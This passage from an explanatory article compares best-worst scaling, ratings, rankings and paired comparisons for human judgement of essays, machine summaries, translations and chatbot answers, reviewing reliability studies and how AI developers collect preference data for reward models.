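The same thing happened with real examiners. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for adaptive pairs of English essays and 0.70 for pairs that didn't depend on earlier results. When examiners compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the adaptive figure fell to 0.82. Yet the scores from the non-adaptive pairs were, if anything, more valid, since they agreed slightly better with the chief examiner's marks and also did better in Benton and Gallacher's table.

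Having a second team judge the same work independently is a safer check. Kimbell describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays that reported a reliability of 0.95, but two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies with reported reliabilities of around 0.9, the teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so the inflation isn't always serious. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, note that researchers commonly use both scale separation and split-half reliability, so it is important to check which one a study reports.

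The software's developers accepted the criticism and changed how it chooses pairs. The original version aimed for pairs in which the better portfolio would win about two times in three. They recommended a wider gap, with the better portfolio winning at least four times in five, and a minimum of 12 to 15 rounds of judging before anyone trusts the reliability figure. Bramley agreed that this would deal with the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

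Best-worst scaling would have the same risk if software grouped items by their provisional scores. Hollis and Westbury avoided it by creating all their tuples before anyone judged them.

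## Does the advantage hold when people judge machine-written text?

In the experiments with words, people judged one property at a time. A chatbot's answer about bread dough takes much longer to read than a word, and it can be clear and well organised but wrong about the gluten. People comparing four such answers have to weigh several qualities at once.

Researchers who evaluate language models have used rating scales most often. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented new summarisation systems. Of the 95 human evaluations it found, 43 used ratings, 14 paired comparisons and 9 best-worst scaling.

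### Do summaries stick to the facts?

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked online workers how well machine-written summaries stuck to the facts in news articles. They took 100 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, where summaries typically have three sentences, and 100 from XSum, where they have one. Four language models summarised every article. Workers either rated all four summaries of an article from 1 to 5 or picked the most and the least factually consistent. Three workers judged each article's summaries with each method.

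This comparison is fairer than most of the experiments with words. Workers using either method read the same article and the same four summaries, and got the same pay. Each worker also judged all four models, so differences in leniency between workers cancelled out.

The table shows two kinds of reliability. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well workers agreed about individual summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Split-half reliability here compares the four models' overall scores, not the scores of single summaries.

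| | CNN/Daily Mail, alpha | CNN/Daily Mail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with "value learning" | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Five-point ratings did badly on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries because workers gave so many summaries a 4 or a 5. The models' averages all fell between 3.86 and 4.02. With 300 ratings per model, each average has a standard error of about 0.06, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Best-worst questions don't let people call two summaries equally good, and they separated the models more clearly. BART came first with both methods, but its lead over the next model was about a third of a standard deviation with best-worst scaling and only about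 an eighth with ratings.

The XSum summaries contained more factual mistakes, and the models' average ratings ranged from 2.79 to 3.43. Tang and colleagues conclude that ratings work well when quality varies this much. However, most of the variation came from one weak model, BERTSUM, which was half a point behind the others. The other three averages were within 0.14 points of each other, about as close as on the first collection. If one of four models is far behind, two halves of the data will correlate strongly even if they disagree about the other three. The XSum result therefore shows that ratings could identify a bad model, but it is weak evidence that they could rank good ones.

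The split-half figures are also imprecise because each correlation covers only four models. Two unrelated sets of four numbers will correlate at 0.46 or more about 27 percent of the time. The small lead for ratings on XSum is therefore very weak evidence, and even the large lead for best-worst scaling on the other collection would be more convincing with more models.

A ten-point scale helped a little on both collections, but the ratings of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were still far from reliable. It didn't reduce scale region bias, which Tang and colleagues measured by comparing the ranges that pairs of workers used. On the five-point scale, the ranges overlapped by 67 percent for CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 88 percent for XSum, and both figures were slightly lower with ten points. The overlap may be higher for XSum because seeing some obviously bad summaries encourages everybody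 to use the whole scale.

Workers were not very consistent over time. When they rated summaries again a week later, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. Tang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for best-worst choices. They report that workers disagreed on 88 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries when rating and 75 percent when choosing, but this comparison favours best-worst scaling because best-worst choices have only three possible outcomes per summary, while ratings have five. If agreement requires all three workers to give the same answer, random clicking would produce disagreement on 96 percent of summaries with ratings and 84 percent with best-worst questions.

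The last row of the table shows what Tang and colleagues call value learning, which is different from Hollis's value scoring. After picking the best and worst summaries, workers also scored the difference between them on a three-point scale, and the researchers used these scores as weights. A choice between nearly equal summaries could then count for less than one that involved a serious mistake. The method improved reliability on both collections. But it asks people for a number again, so someone who calls every difference large may have more influence than someone who calls them all small.

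### Faults and matters of degree

Steen and Markert found that the better method depends on the quality being judged. They compared seven-point ratings with full rankings, in which people ordered five summaries of an article without ties. Like best-worst scaling, full ranking replaces numbers with comparisons. The summaries came from four systems and a human writer, and the 100 articles were again from CNN and the Daily Mail. People judged either how coherent or how repetitive the summaries were.

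| | Ratings, alpha | Rankings, alpha | Ratings, split-half | Rankings, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Coherence is a matter of degree. Two summaries may both deserve a 5 while one reads a little more smoothly, and a ranking records that difference. Repetition is more like a fault that a summary either has or doesn't have, and most of these summaries didn't have it. Raters could give all of those a 7, but people who ranked them had to invent an order, and some complained that this was difficult.

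Best-worst questions have the same problem with rare faults. Suppose one summary in ten repeats itself, and a reader has to pick the most and the least repetitive of four. In 66 percent of questions, none of the four repeats itself, so both picks are arbitrary. In another 29 percent, exactly one does, so the reader can identify the most repetitive summary but has to guess the least repetitive. Only about 5 percent of questions contain two or more faulty summaries. Ratings avoid this guessing because they allow ties.

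This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' results. Most of their CNN and Daily Mail summaries had few factual errors, yet forcing people to choose made the scores more reliable. One explanation is that factual consistency comes in more degrees than repetition, since a summary can exaggerate slightly without being plainly false. Another is that a best-worst question leaves the middle two summaries unordered, while a ranking makes people order all five.

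Another possible explanation is that when all the summaries seemed equally consistent, workers chose by some other quality, such as how well a summary was written. Tang and colleagues had told them to choose even in those cases. If most workers relied on the same quality, their scores would be reliable but not valid. Comparing the scores with an expert's count of factual errors would help to test this.

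Ranking took less time than rating, so it was the more efficient way to reach a given accuracy when people judged coherence. When they judged repetition, rating was more efficient in small studies, but ranking became equally efficient as people did more work.

Steen and Markert also show that, when comparing systems, it is better to give each person different articles than to have several people judge the same ones. Relying on very few people is risky. In their simulations where three people judged everything and the analysis treated all their judgements as independent, a standard test found a difference between equally good systems about 40 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

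### Scores relative to a reference

In magnitude estimation, people see a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and score other texts in proportion to it, so one that seems twice as good gets 200. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) introduced a version in which people judge all the texts relative to one another. The study tested it on sentences that three systems had generated from structured data, with three workers judging each sentence. Agreement about overall quality, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 with the new version, 0.60 with ordinary magnitude estimation and 0.41 with six-point ratings.

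Giving workers a separate task for each criterion was a simpler change, and it mattered at least as much. The figure of 0.41 comes from workers who judged overall quality, naturalness and informativeness separately. When workers judged all three in one task, agreement on ratings of overall quality was only 0.02. Separating the tasks also reduced the correlation between ratings of naturalness and overall quality from 0.54 to about zero, so people were no longer giving the same score to both. But agreement on ratings of informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

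In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) compared six-point ratings with a method they call best-worst scaling, although workers ranked all the replies from best to worst. Forty workers used each method to judge chatbot replies in 50 Reddit conversations. On a measure of consistency that ignores differences in leniency, rankings did no better than ratings: both scored 0.75 for readability, and ratings scored 0.83 for coherence against 0.80 for rankings. On a measure that counts those differences as disagreement, ratings fell to 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence, while rankings scored the same as before because leniency can't affect them.

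Magnitude estimation had the highest agreement, with 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence when a human-written reply had a fixed score of 100. But it took about 43 minutes, compared with 33 for the other two methods. Workers' scores for readability and coherence were also more correlated, at 0.79 compared with 0.5 for rankings and 0.1 for ratings. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that people stayed close to the reference score. If so, some of the high agreement came from everyone seeing the same number, and the scores may be less valid than they look.

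Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated this experiment with new judges and got similar results, according to van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*. Van Miltenburg and colleagues got different results when they repeated another study, which had used best-worst scaling to evaluate computer-generated basketball reports. Workers saw two reports at a time, so the task was really paired comparison. A template-based system that came last on every quality in the original study beat all the other systems and the human writers in the repeat, winning between 59 and 72 percent of its comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.04 and 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original.

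The two groups of workers may have differed, and the original researchers had kept no exact record of their quality checks. One check, as they remembered it, barred workers from later batches if they judged a template report more coherent than a human one. This check assumed part of the result in advance, although the template system still won. Asking people to choose doesn't guarantee a stable result if the workers are careless or don't share a standard.

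### Newer models

All the systems in these experiments are long out of date. Current chatbots rarely repeat whole sentences or produce garbled replies, so people now have to judge subtler differences between longer texts. Studies with more recent models have mostly tested pairwise comparisons rather than best-worst questions, and those models are now outdated too.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) used material much closer to a chatbot's answers. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the same retrieved documents to write responses of about 250 words to search queries. Online workers compared 1,352 pairs of responses on seven qualities, including coherence and depth, and other workers rated 47 of the responses on four-point scales. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.41 for pairs and 0.21 for ratings.

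The researchers calculated both figures after correcting for unreliable workers. Before the correction, alpha for pairs was only 0.19, so screening the workers made about as much difference as changing the question. Even the remaining workers may have been skimming. Workers spent an average of 25 minutes on 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair to read about 500 words and answer seven questions.

About a fifth of the pairs were so close that workers couldn't reach a majority on most of the qualities. Without these pairs, alpha rose to 0.48. Three experts judged 30 of the close pairs and agreed barely more than they would have by chance, though they chose the neutral option more often than the workers did. Forced choices on such pairs are mostly noise, and close pairs are likely to become more common as models improve.

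Experts also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements rather than text, judges' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One judge gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 percent of ratings, and another in 81 percent. The judges agreed more when they compared pairs, but they still differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to 26 percent of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

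Seeing two texts together may also help people notice mistakes. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations, including some by GPT-4. When two translations of a Chinese passage contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27 percent of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68 percent when they saw both together. For translations from English to German, consistency rose from 45 to 79 percent. The translators marked the single translations a year earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

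Benton and Gallacher found no such benefit for school essays. This may be because two translations of one passage often share an error, while two essays rarely do. Chatbot answers to the same prompt probably share errors more often than essays but less often than translations. If two answers make the same false claim about yeast, a reader who sees them together is less likely to penalise only one of them.

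When people marked errors, seeing the translations side by side instead of one at a time raised agreement about which was better, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for German. Choosing the better translation without marking errors gave 0.24 for both languages. Song and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to weigh accuracy against style without first marking errors. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest passages. Choosing was about a third cheaper than marking errors one translation at a time, and the two methods almost always gave the same result about which system was better.

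Some researchers now use both ratings and comparisons. For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translators marked errors and gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. In a separate task, translators compared pairs of translations for accuracy, fluency and style, one quality at a time.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared best-worst scaling with ratings from 0 to 6 on translated paragraphs from novels and other literary works. They assumed that published human translations were better than the output of GPT-4o and eight other systems, so a reliable method should favour them. Students preferred the human translations 81 percent of the time with best-worst scaling, but only 42 percent of the time with ratings.

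The gap probably overstates the advantage of best-worst scaling. A tie between a human and a machine translation counted as a failure for ratings. Best-worst questions didn't allow ties, so someone who couldn't tell the two apart would still sometimes guess correctly. Students also rated the output of every system but made best-worst choices among only the four or five strongest translations. When professional translators rated a similar selection on the same scale, they preferred the human versions 94 percent of the time, more often than students did with best-worst questions.

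## What does a best-worst choice fail to record, and when do ratings win?

A best-worst question always produces a best answer, even when every answer is bad. Suppose one person asks a chatbot why bread dough has to rest, and another asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. The four answers about bread are all good, but the four about bleach all say the mixture is safe, although it gives off poisonous gas. The least bad of these also tells the user to open a window.

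| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent value, bread answers | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Latent value, bleach answers | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-worst choice for either prompt | best | | | worst |

A reader who makes no mistakes gives the best bleach answer a score of 1 and the worst bread answer a score of −1, so the dangerous answer scores higher. More readers wouldn't help, because choices in the maxdiff model depend only on the differences between latent values, and these are the same for both prompts. Ratings would separate the two sets easily, even if one reader were two points more lenient than another.

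Reward models that learn from comparisons have the same limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns against reading their raw scores as absolute measures of quality.

### Giving the scores a zero point

Anchored best-worst scaling adds an absolute judgement. After picking the best and worst of four items, people say whether all, some or none are good enough. Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, credits the idea to Louviere and explains how to score the answers by treating the threshold of acceptability as an extra item. If all four items are acceptable, the threshold ranks below them. If none is, it ranks above them. If some are, it ranks between the best and worst items. The model fixes the threshold at zero, so a positive score means an item is acceptable.

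Orme, whose employer sells software for best-worst surveys, tested this with 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. After one group judged the whole list, Orme split it into the 12 most and 12 least important features and gave each new group of 54 to 60 people only one half. Ordinary best-worst scores could not have shown which half mattered more. With the extra question, every feature in the more important half scored above every feature in the less important half. The question added about three seconds, or 14 percent, to the time each task took.

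Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021) point out in *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* that the answer "some" doesn't settle whether the middle items are acceptable. They tested other wordings with sets of three. Asking how many of the three were acceptable located the threshold most accurately in simulations, but people contradicted themselves more often when answering it. In a study of non-profit organisations, people classified 82 percent of the organisations consistently when asked how many were acceptable, 89 percent when asked to choose "all, some or none", and 92 percent when asked only about the middle item. Beisecker and colleagues recommend asking only about the middle item, though part of its advantage in consistency arises because a question about one item gives people fewer chances to contradict themselves.

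A simpler approach is to finish all the best-worst questions and then ask about each item once. *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity* (Schramm and Lichters, 2024) compared this with "all, some or none" in an experiment where 448 people chose among 16 video games. The two versions predicted people's later choices about equally well. Whether the questions had consequences mattered much more. When people had a chance of winning a game they had picked, with its price taken out of their prize, the scores predicted 64 to 66 percent of later choices. When the questions were hypothetical, the scores predicted 46 to 50 percent, and people overstated how much they would buy. People paid to judge chatbot answers don't have to rely on those answers either, so they may call too many acceptable.

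Anchoring also brings back part of the problem that best-worst scaling avoids, because, as Orme concedes, one person's threshold may not match another's. A nine-point rating depends on eight personal cut-offs, while an anchored choice depends on one, and a lenient reader can distort the level but not the order. *A new subjective well-being index using anchored best-worst scaling* (Burke, Rose and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to well-being, where the level matters as much as the order.

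Putting the same reference answer in every tuple for a prompt gives all readers a common threshold. The reference could be a short, correct answer that an expert considers just good enough. If readers pick it as worst, the other three answers are all better, and if they pick it as best, the other three are all worse. This gives the same kind of result as asking whether all, some or none of the answers are acceptable, but it doesn't depend on each reader's own standard.

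However, the reference takes up one of the four places, and when readers pick it as best or worst, the question settles only two of the three pairs among the new answers. A reference about bread also can't be used for a question about bleach, so somebody has to write one for every prompt and make sure the references are all equally good, which is itself an absolute judgement.

### Rejecting every answer

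Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a version for AI preference data in which readers pick the best answer or reject them all. An answer's score is then

log(share of readers who choose it / share who reject everything)

If 60 percent of readers choose A and 20 percent reject everything, A scores log 3, or about 1.10. A score below zero means that more readers reject everything than choose that answer. The threshold can differ between prompts, since readers may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem.

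A zero point matters when a system generates several answers and shows the user the best one, because without it the reward model has no threshold for rejecting a bad answer. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue the openings of 1,000 film reviews in a positive tone, and a reward model with a zero point chose among the results. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judges. With one candidate per review, the reward model wrongly accepted 104 bad continuations. When it chose the best of 32, it accepted 210, although average quality rose. Each extra candidate is another chance for a bad text to get a high score by mistake. Generating the candidates in two batches of 16, and raising the threshold as their number grew, reduced the number of wrongly accepted continuations to 63 with only a small loss of average quality.

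A reader who rejects every answer doesn't show which was the least bad. Asking for the best and worst first, and then about acceptability, records both. But the order of the questions can change the threshold for acceptability. Beisecker and colleagues cite choice experiments in which people rejected every option twice as often when rejection was a separate question. Their own best-worst surveys were less sensitive to how the question was asked, and every wording they tried gave the same result for which organisations the average person would support.

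### Gaps and ties

Even with a zero point, one reader's picks don't show how far apart the answers are. A reader makes the same picks for answers worth 8, 7, 6 and 3 as for answers worth 8, 7.9, 7.8 and 7.7. Disagreements between readers reveal some of the spacing, and Orme (2018) reports in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* that pooled choices recover the relative distances between items as well as their order.

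Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that agreement on which answer is better doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, but the second difference matters far more.

They also prove that no method that learns only which answers are better can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their preference data are identical, so any method has to recommend the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Best-worst picks have the same limitation because they only order answers within a prompt. But the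 proof requires a method to work for every possible set of priorities. A developer who already knows that medicine matters more can give medical prompts extra weight.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask readers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected such judgements on more than 25,000 pairs, and readers reported that each took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. In one test, readers also chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. A method that used the amounts picked the reader's preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for one that used plain choices. But the payments were hypothetical, and people differ in how freely they spend imaginary money. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which is also a common correction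 for ratings.

Best-worst choices also fail to record some ties. In *Experimental Measurement of Preferences in Health Care Using Best-Worst Scaling (BWS)*, Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues count fewer ties as an advantage of best-worst scaling over ratings, because people who rate items tend to call everything important. Fewer ties are an advantage only if people can tell the items apart.

Answers to the same prompt may often be equally good. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) took 100 legal questions with six sets of retrieved documents each, and compared every pair of answers by a fixed rule. The rule checked first whether an answer was right to attempt the question, then whether the documents supported it, and then whether it was correct and complete. Of 3,600 pairs, 1,220 had a winner. The rule ignored style, so a human reader would probably have found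 more differences, though not necessarily important ones.

If four answers are equally good, ten readers picking the best and worst at random will give them scores with a standard deviation of about 0.22 around zero. Someone looking only at the scores could easily mistake this random variation for a small difference in quality.

### How the other answers affect a choice

The usual scoring models assume that the odds of preferring one answer to another stay the same regardless of the other answers in the tuple. Rho and Lee consider this a tolerable approximation for answers to a single prompt, but warn that similar alternatives would need a more complex model. Answers from the same chatbot are often very similar.

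Suppose half the readers want a short answer about bread and half want a detailed one. Answer A is short, B is detailed, C is mediocre and D is terrible. A and B each get half the best picks, and D gets all the worst picks, so A and B both score 0.5. Now replace C with a near-copy of B. Readers who want detail split their picks between the two, so B's score falls to 0.25 while A's stays at 0.5, even though B is no worse than before and readers are still evenly divided between A and B.

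People's preferences can also change with the alternatives offered. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is also available. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. Beisecker and colleagues cite evidence that an option to choose nothing strengthens the attraction effect and weakens the compromise effect, so adding this option as a zero point may itself change which answer people prefer.

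The other items shown can also affect the amount of error. In Orme's study of drive-throughs, people who saw only the weaker features chose less consistently, which made the differences between those features look smaller. A set of four bad chatbot answers might have the same effect. Ratings can also be affected when a reader sees all the answers together, but rating each one on its own screen at least removes the influence of the answers beside it.

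### The cost of reading

People can compare four words in a few seconds, but at about 240 words a minute they need a little over four minutes just to read four 250-word answers. If each answer appeared in eight tuples, as words do in a typical design, people would spend more than eight minutes in total reading it, compared with about three minutes for three separate ratings. This difference disappears when one person has to read all the answers to a prompt anyway.

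Having to remember several answers may add errors. By the end of the fourth answer, a reader may have forgotten a detail in the first, and has to reread it or rely on a vague impression. In the earlier example of two answers half a point apart, random error made the reader prefer the worse one 36 percent of the time. If remembering makes those errors 50 percent larger, that rises to 41 percent. Best-worst questions can also be slow, even with short items. In the study of life values, they took almost twice as long as ranking.

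Shah and colleagues timed online workers on seven tasks, one involving paragraphs of text. For each task, 100 workers either gave every item a number or saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The table uses revised figures from a later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). To count scoring errors, the researchers checked the order of each worker's consecutive scores and counted a tie as half an error. The last two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed.

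| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median seconds, comparing | Median seconds, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 | 181 |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 | 144 |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 42% | 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 | 342 |
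| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 | 185 |

Workers who compared finished every task faster, but they probably answered fewer questions, because each comparison covers two items. If the eight paragraphs made four pairs, each comparison took 79 seconds and each score took 66. Comparing also reduced errors very little in this spelling task, and the error rate was not far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Counting spelling mistakes isn't much like judging helpfulness, but these results give little reason to expect comparisons to save much time on long texts.

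### When comparing beats scoring

Shah and colleagues also worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for the information they lose. They assume that every item has one true value shared by all workers. A score equals that value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. In a comparison, the worker perceives the difference between two values with an error of standard deviation c, and reports only which item seems higher. All errors are independent, and the true values lie within a known range. Every item or pair gets the same number of judgements.

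Under these assumptions, with N items and m judgements, the average squared error of the estimated values is s²N/m for scores and between two multiples of c²N/m for comparisons. Those multiples depend on the noise and the range of values, but not on N or m. So if comparing is much less noisy than scoring, it is better whatever the number of items or judgements, provided there are enough judgements for the formulas to hold.

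A case with two answers shows why. With scores, each answer gets m/2 judgements, and the estimated gap between them has a variance of 4s²/m. With comparisons, all m judgements compare the same pair, and the size of the majority indicates the gap, as in Thurstone's study of crimes. If the answers are equally good, the estimated gap has a variance of about 1.57c²/m. Doubling m halves both variances, so which method is better doesn't depend on m.

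The first part of the general proof constructs many sets of values that would produce almost the same choices, so no method of analysis could reliably tell them apart. The second part shows that a standard statistical estimate comes within a constant factor of this limit on accuracy.

The table extends the two-answer case to wider gaps. Its last two columns give the largest ratio of c to s at which comparing the answers still estimates the gap more precisely than rating them.

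| Gap between the answers | Readers who pick the better one | Limit on c/s, same number of judgements | Limit on c/s, same amount of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 1 × c | 84% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 2 × c | 98% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 3 × c | 99.9% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

If people compared two answers by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, c would be 1.41 times s. Comparing would then be better for very close answers if effort were measured by the number of judgements, but not if it were measured by the amount of reading. For comparing to be better for the same amount of reading, people must judge more accurately than they would by subtracting scores. This is easier to achieve with best-worst questions than with pairs, because reading four answers settles five pairs, although the five results are not independent.

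Comparisons are a poor way to measure large gaps between answers because almost everyone makes the same choice. Majorities of 98 and 99.9 percent are hard to tell apart without many readers. This doesn't matter when a project only needs to know which answer is better.

The published result doesn't show exactly when scores become more accurate than comparisons. If the values lie between −1 and 1 and c is 1, the upper limit on the error of comparisons in the 2014 paper is more than 500 million times the lower limit. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot with both methods, on items whose true values are known. Their own data followed the expected pattern. With five workers per method, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.17 against 0.33) and slightly less error for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had hardly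 reduced the noise, the two methods were equally accurate.

The theory leaves out leniency and other personal habits, so it makes scores look better than they should when different people judge different items. It also leaves out biases that everyone shares, so a pilot needs items whose quality is known independently, not just items that readers agree about.

### What a badly calibrated score can still show

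Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only the order of each person's ratings loses some information, even when raters use the scale in completely different ways, which is when this is usually advised. They consider two items and two raters, and assign each rater one item at random. Each rater may distort the true values in any way that keeps better items scored higher. The main result assumes no random error, though an extension allows for it.

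When each rater scores only one item, there is no ranking to keep, so anyone who ignores the scores can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score isn't always better than guessing. If one rater always gives higher scores than the other, the item that rater happens to read will win, and it will be the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. If a rule picks the item with the lower score for some pair of scores, it does no better than guessing when both raters are perfectly calibrated and give exactly those scores.

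A rule that includes some chance does beat guessing. It usually chooses the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is larger. For a gap g, one version chooses the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + g/(1 + g)) / 2

In the earlier example, the lenient rater adds two points and the strict rater subtracts one. Answer A is worth 7 and answer B is worth 6.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
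|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater reads A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 90% |
| Lenient rater reads B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 17% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule chooses the better answer about 53 percent of the time. It works because, for any two raters, the gap is larger when the better answer has the higher score. Each rater would score A above B, so their two scores for A add up to more than their two scores for B. Rearranging that inequality shows that A's lead in one assignment is greater than B's lead in the other. A rule that is more likely to choose the higher-scored answer when its lead is larger will therefore be right more than half the time.

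Wang and Shah extend this to longer lists in which each rater scores a pair of items. Their method first uses the order of the scores, then uses their sizes to help place neighbouring items that nobody has compared. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only the order.

The result assumes that ratings and choices would put the items in the same order, so it doesn't show that asking for ratings is better than asking for choices. Wang and Shah say this assumption is more realistic for slow, careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, where they also expect comparing to lose its speed advantage. Judging long chatbot answers may be more like reviewing papers than like doing quick online tasks.

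The gain is also small, and guarding against every possible distortion reduces accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated raters, always choosing the higher score would have been right every time, while the cautious rule was right a little over 60 percent of the time. When one rater was heavily biased, the cautious rule was right about 54 or 55 percent of the time, while choosing the higher score was no better than guessing. Having the same person rate both answers would have given the correct order every time in both cases.

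## Do AI developers collect ratings or comparisons, and which has worked better?

Most developers train on comparisons, which Lambert calls common practice. He notes that developers who also collect ratings often keep them only as extra information about each answer. But companies publish little about how they gather human judgements. When Lambert's book was last revised, in September 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how that data was collected.

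### The formats in use

The simplest format is a choice between two answers. For Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two of the model's answers. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta collected these choices in weekly batches because a reward model becomes less accurate when the chatbot's answers change. On the public website Arena, visitors choose between answers from two different models or declare a tie.

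Other developers ask how much better the preferred answer is. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its models, describes five options, from "Completion A is much better" through a tie to "Completion B is much better". Cohere used these choices to evaluate models. For training, Nvidia collected graded choices on more than 40,000 pairs of answers (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Annotators chose from six levels of preference, with no tie, or said that neither answer was valid.

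In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts. Someone who has read a long article can judge four summaries of it almost as easily as two, so showing four yields more comparisons for the time spent reading the article. Picking the best settles three of the six possible pairs. Also asking for the worst would settle two more without any extra reading.

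Best-of-four choices are still in use. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with more than 233,000 comparisons from people in five countries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed part of it, turning 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 pairs, three for each choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, preference datasets typically show people at most four answers. A best-worst question would therefore fit an existing format.

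Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. If there are no ties, ranking nine answers shows which is preferred in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the best and worst shows this for only 15. Before ranking, people rated every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The instructions encouraged ties between similar answers, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs when they trained the reward model.

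Some developers train on the ratings themselves. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Nvidia dataset in which annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots are a two-point rating scale.

The table shows what one reader's judgement records in each format when there are four answers to a prompt.

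| Format | Pairs settled, out of six | Size of the gap | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two of the answers | 1 | no | no |
| Graded choice between two of the answers | 1 | yes | no |
| Best of four | 3 | no | no |
| Best and worst of four | 5 | no | no |
| Full ranking | 6, minus any ties | no | no |
| Separate ratings | 6, minus any ties | yes | yes |

Developers can add other questions to a comparison to collect information the choice alone would miss. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators chose between two answers, then marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice in writing. The yes-or-no marks show whether both answers are bad.

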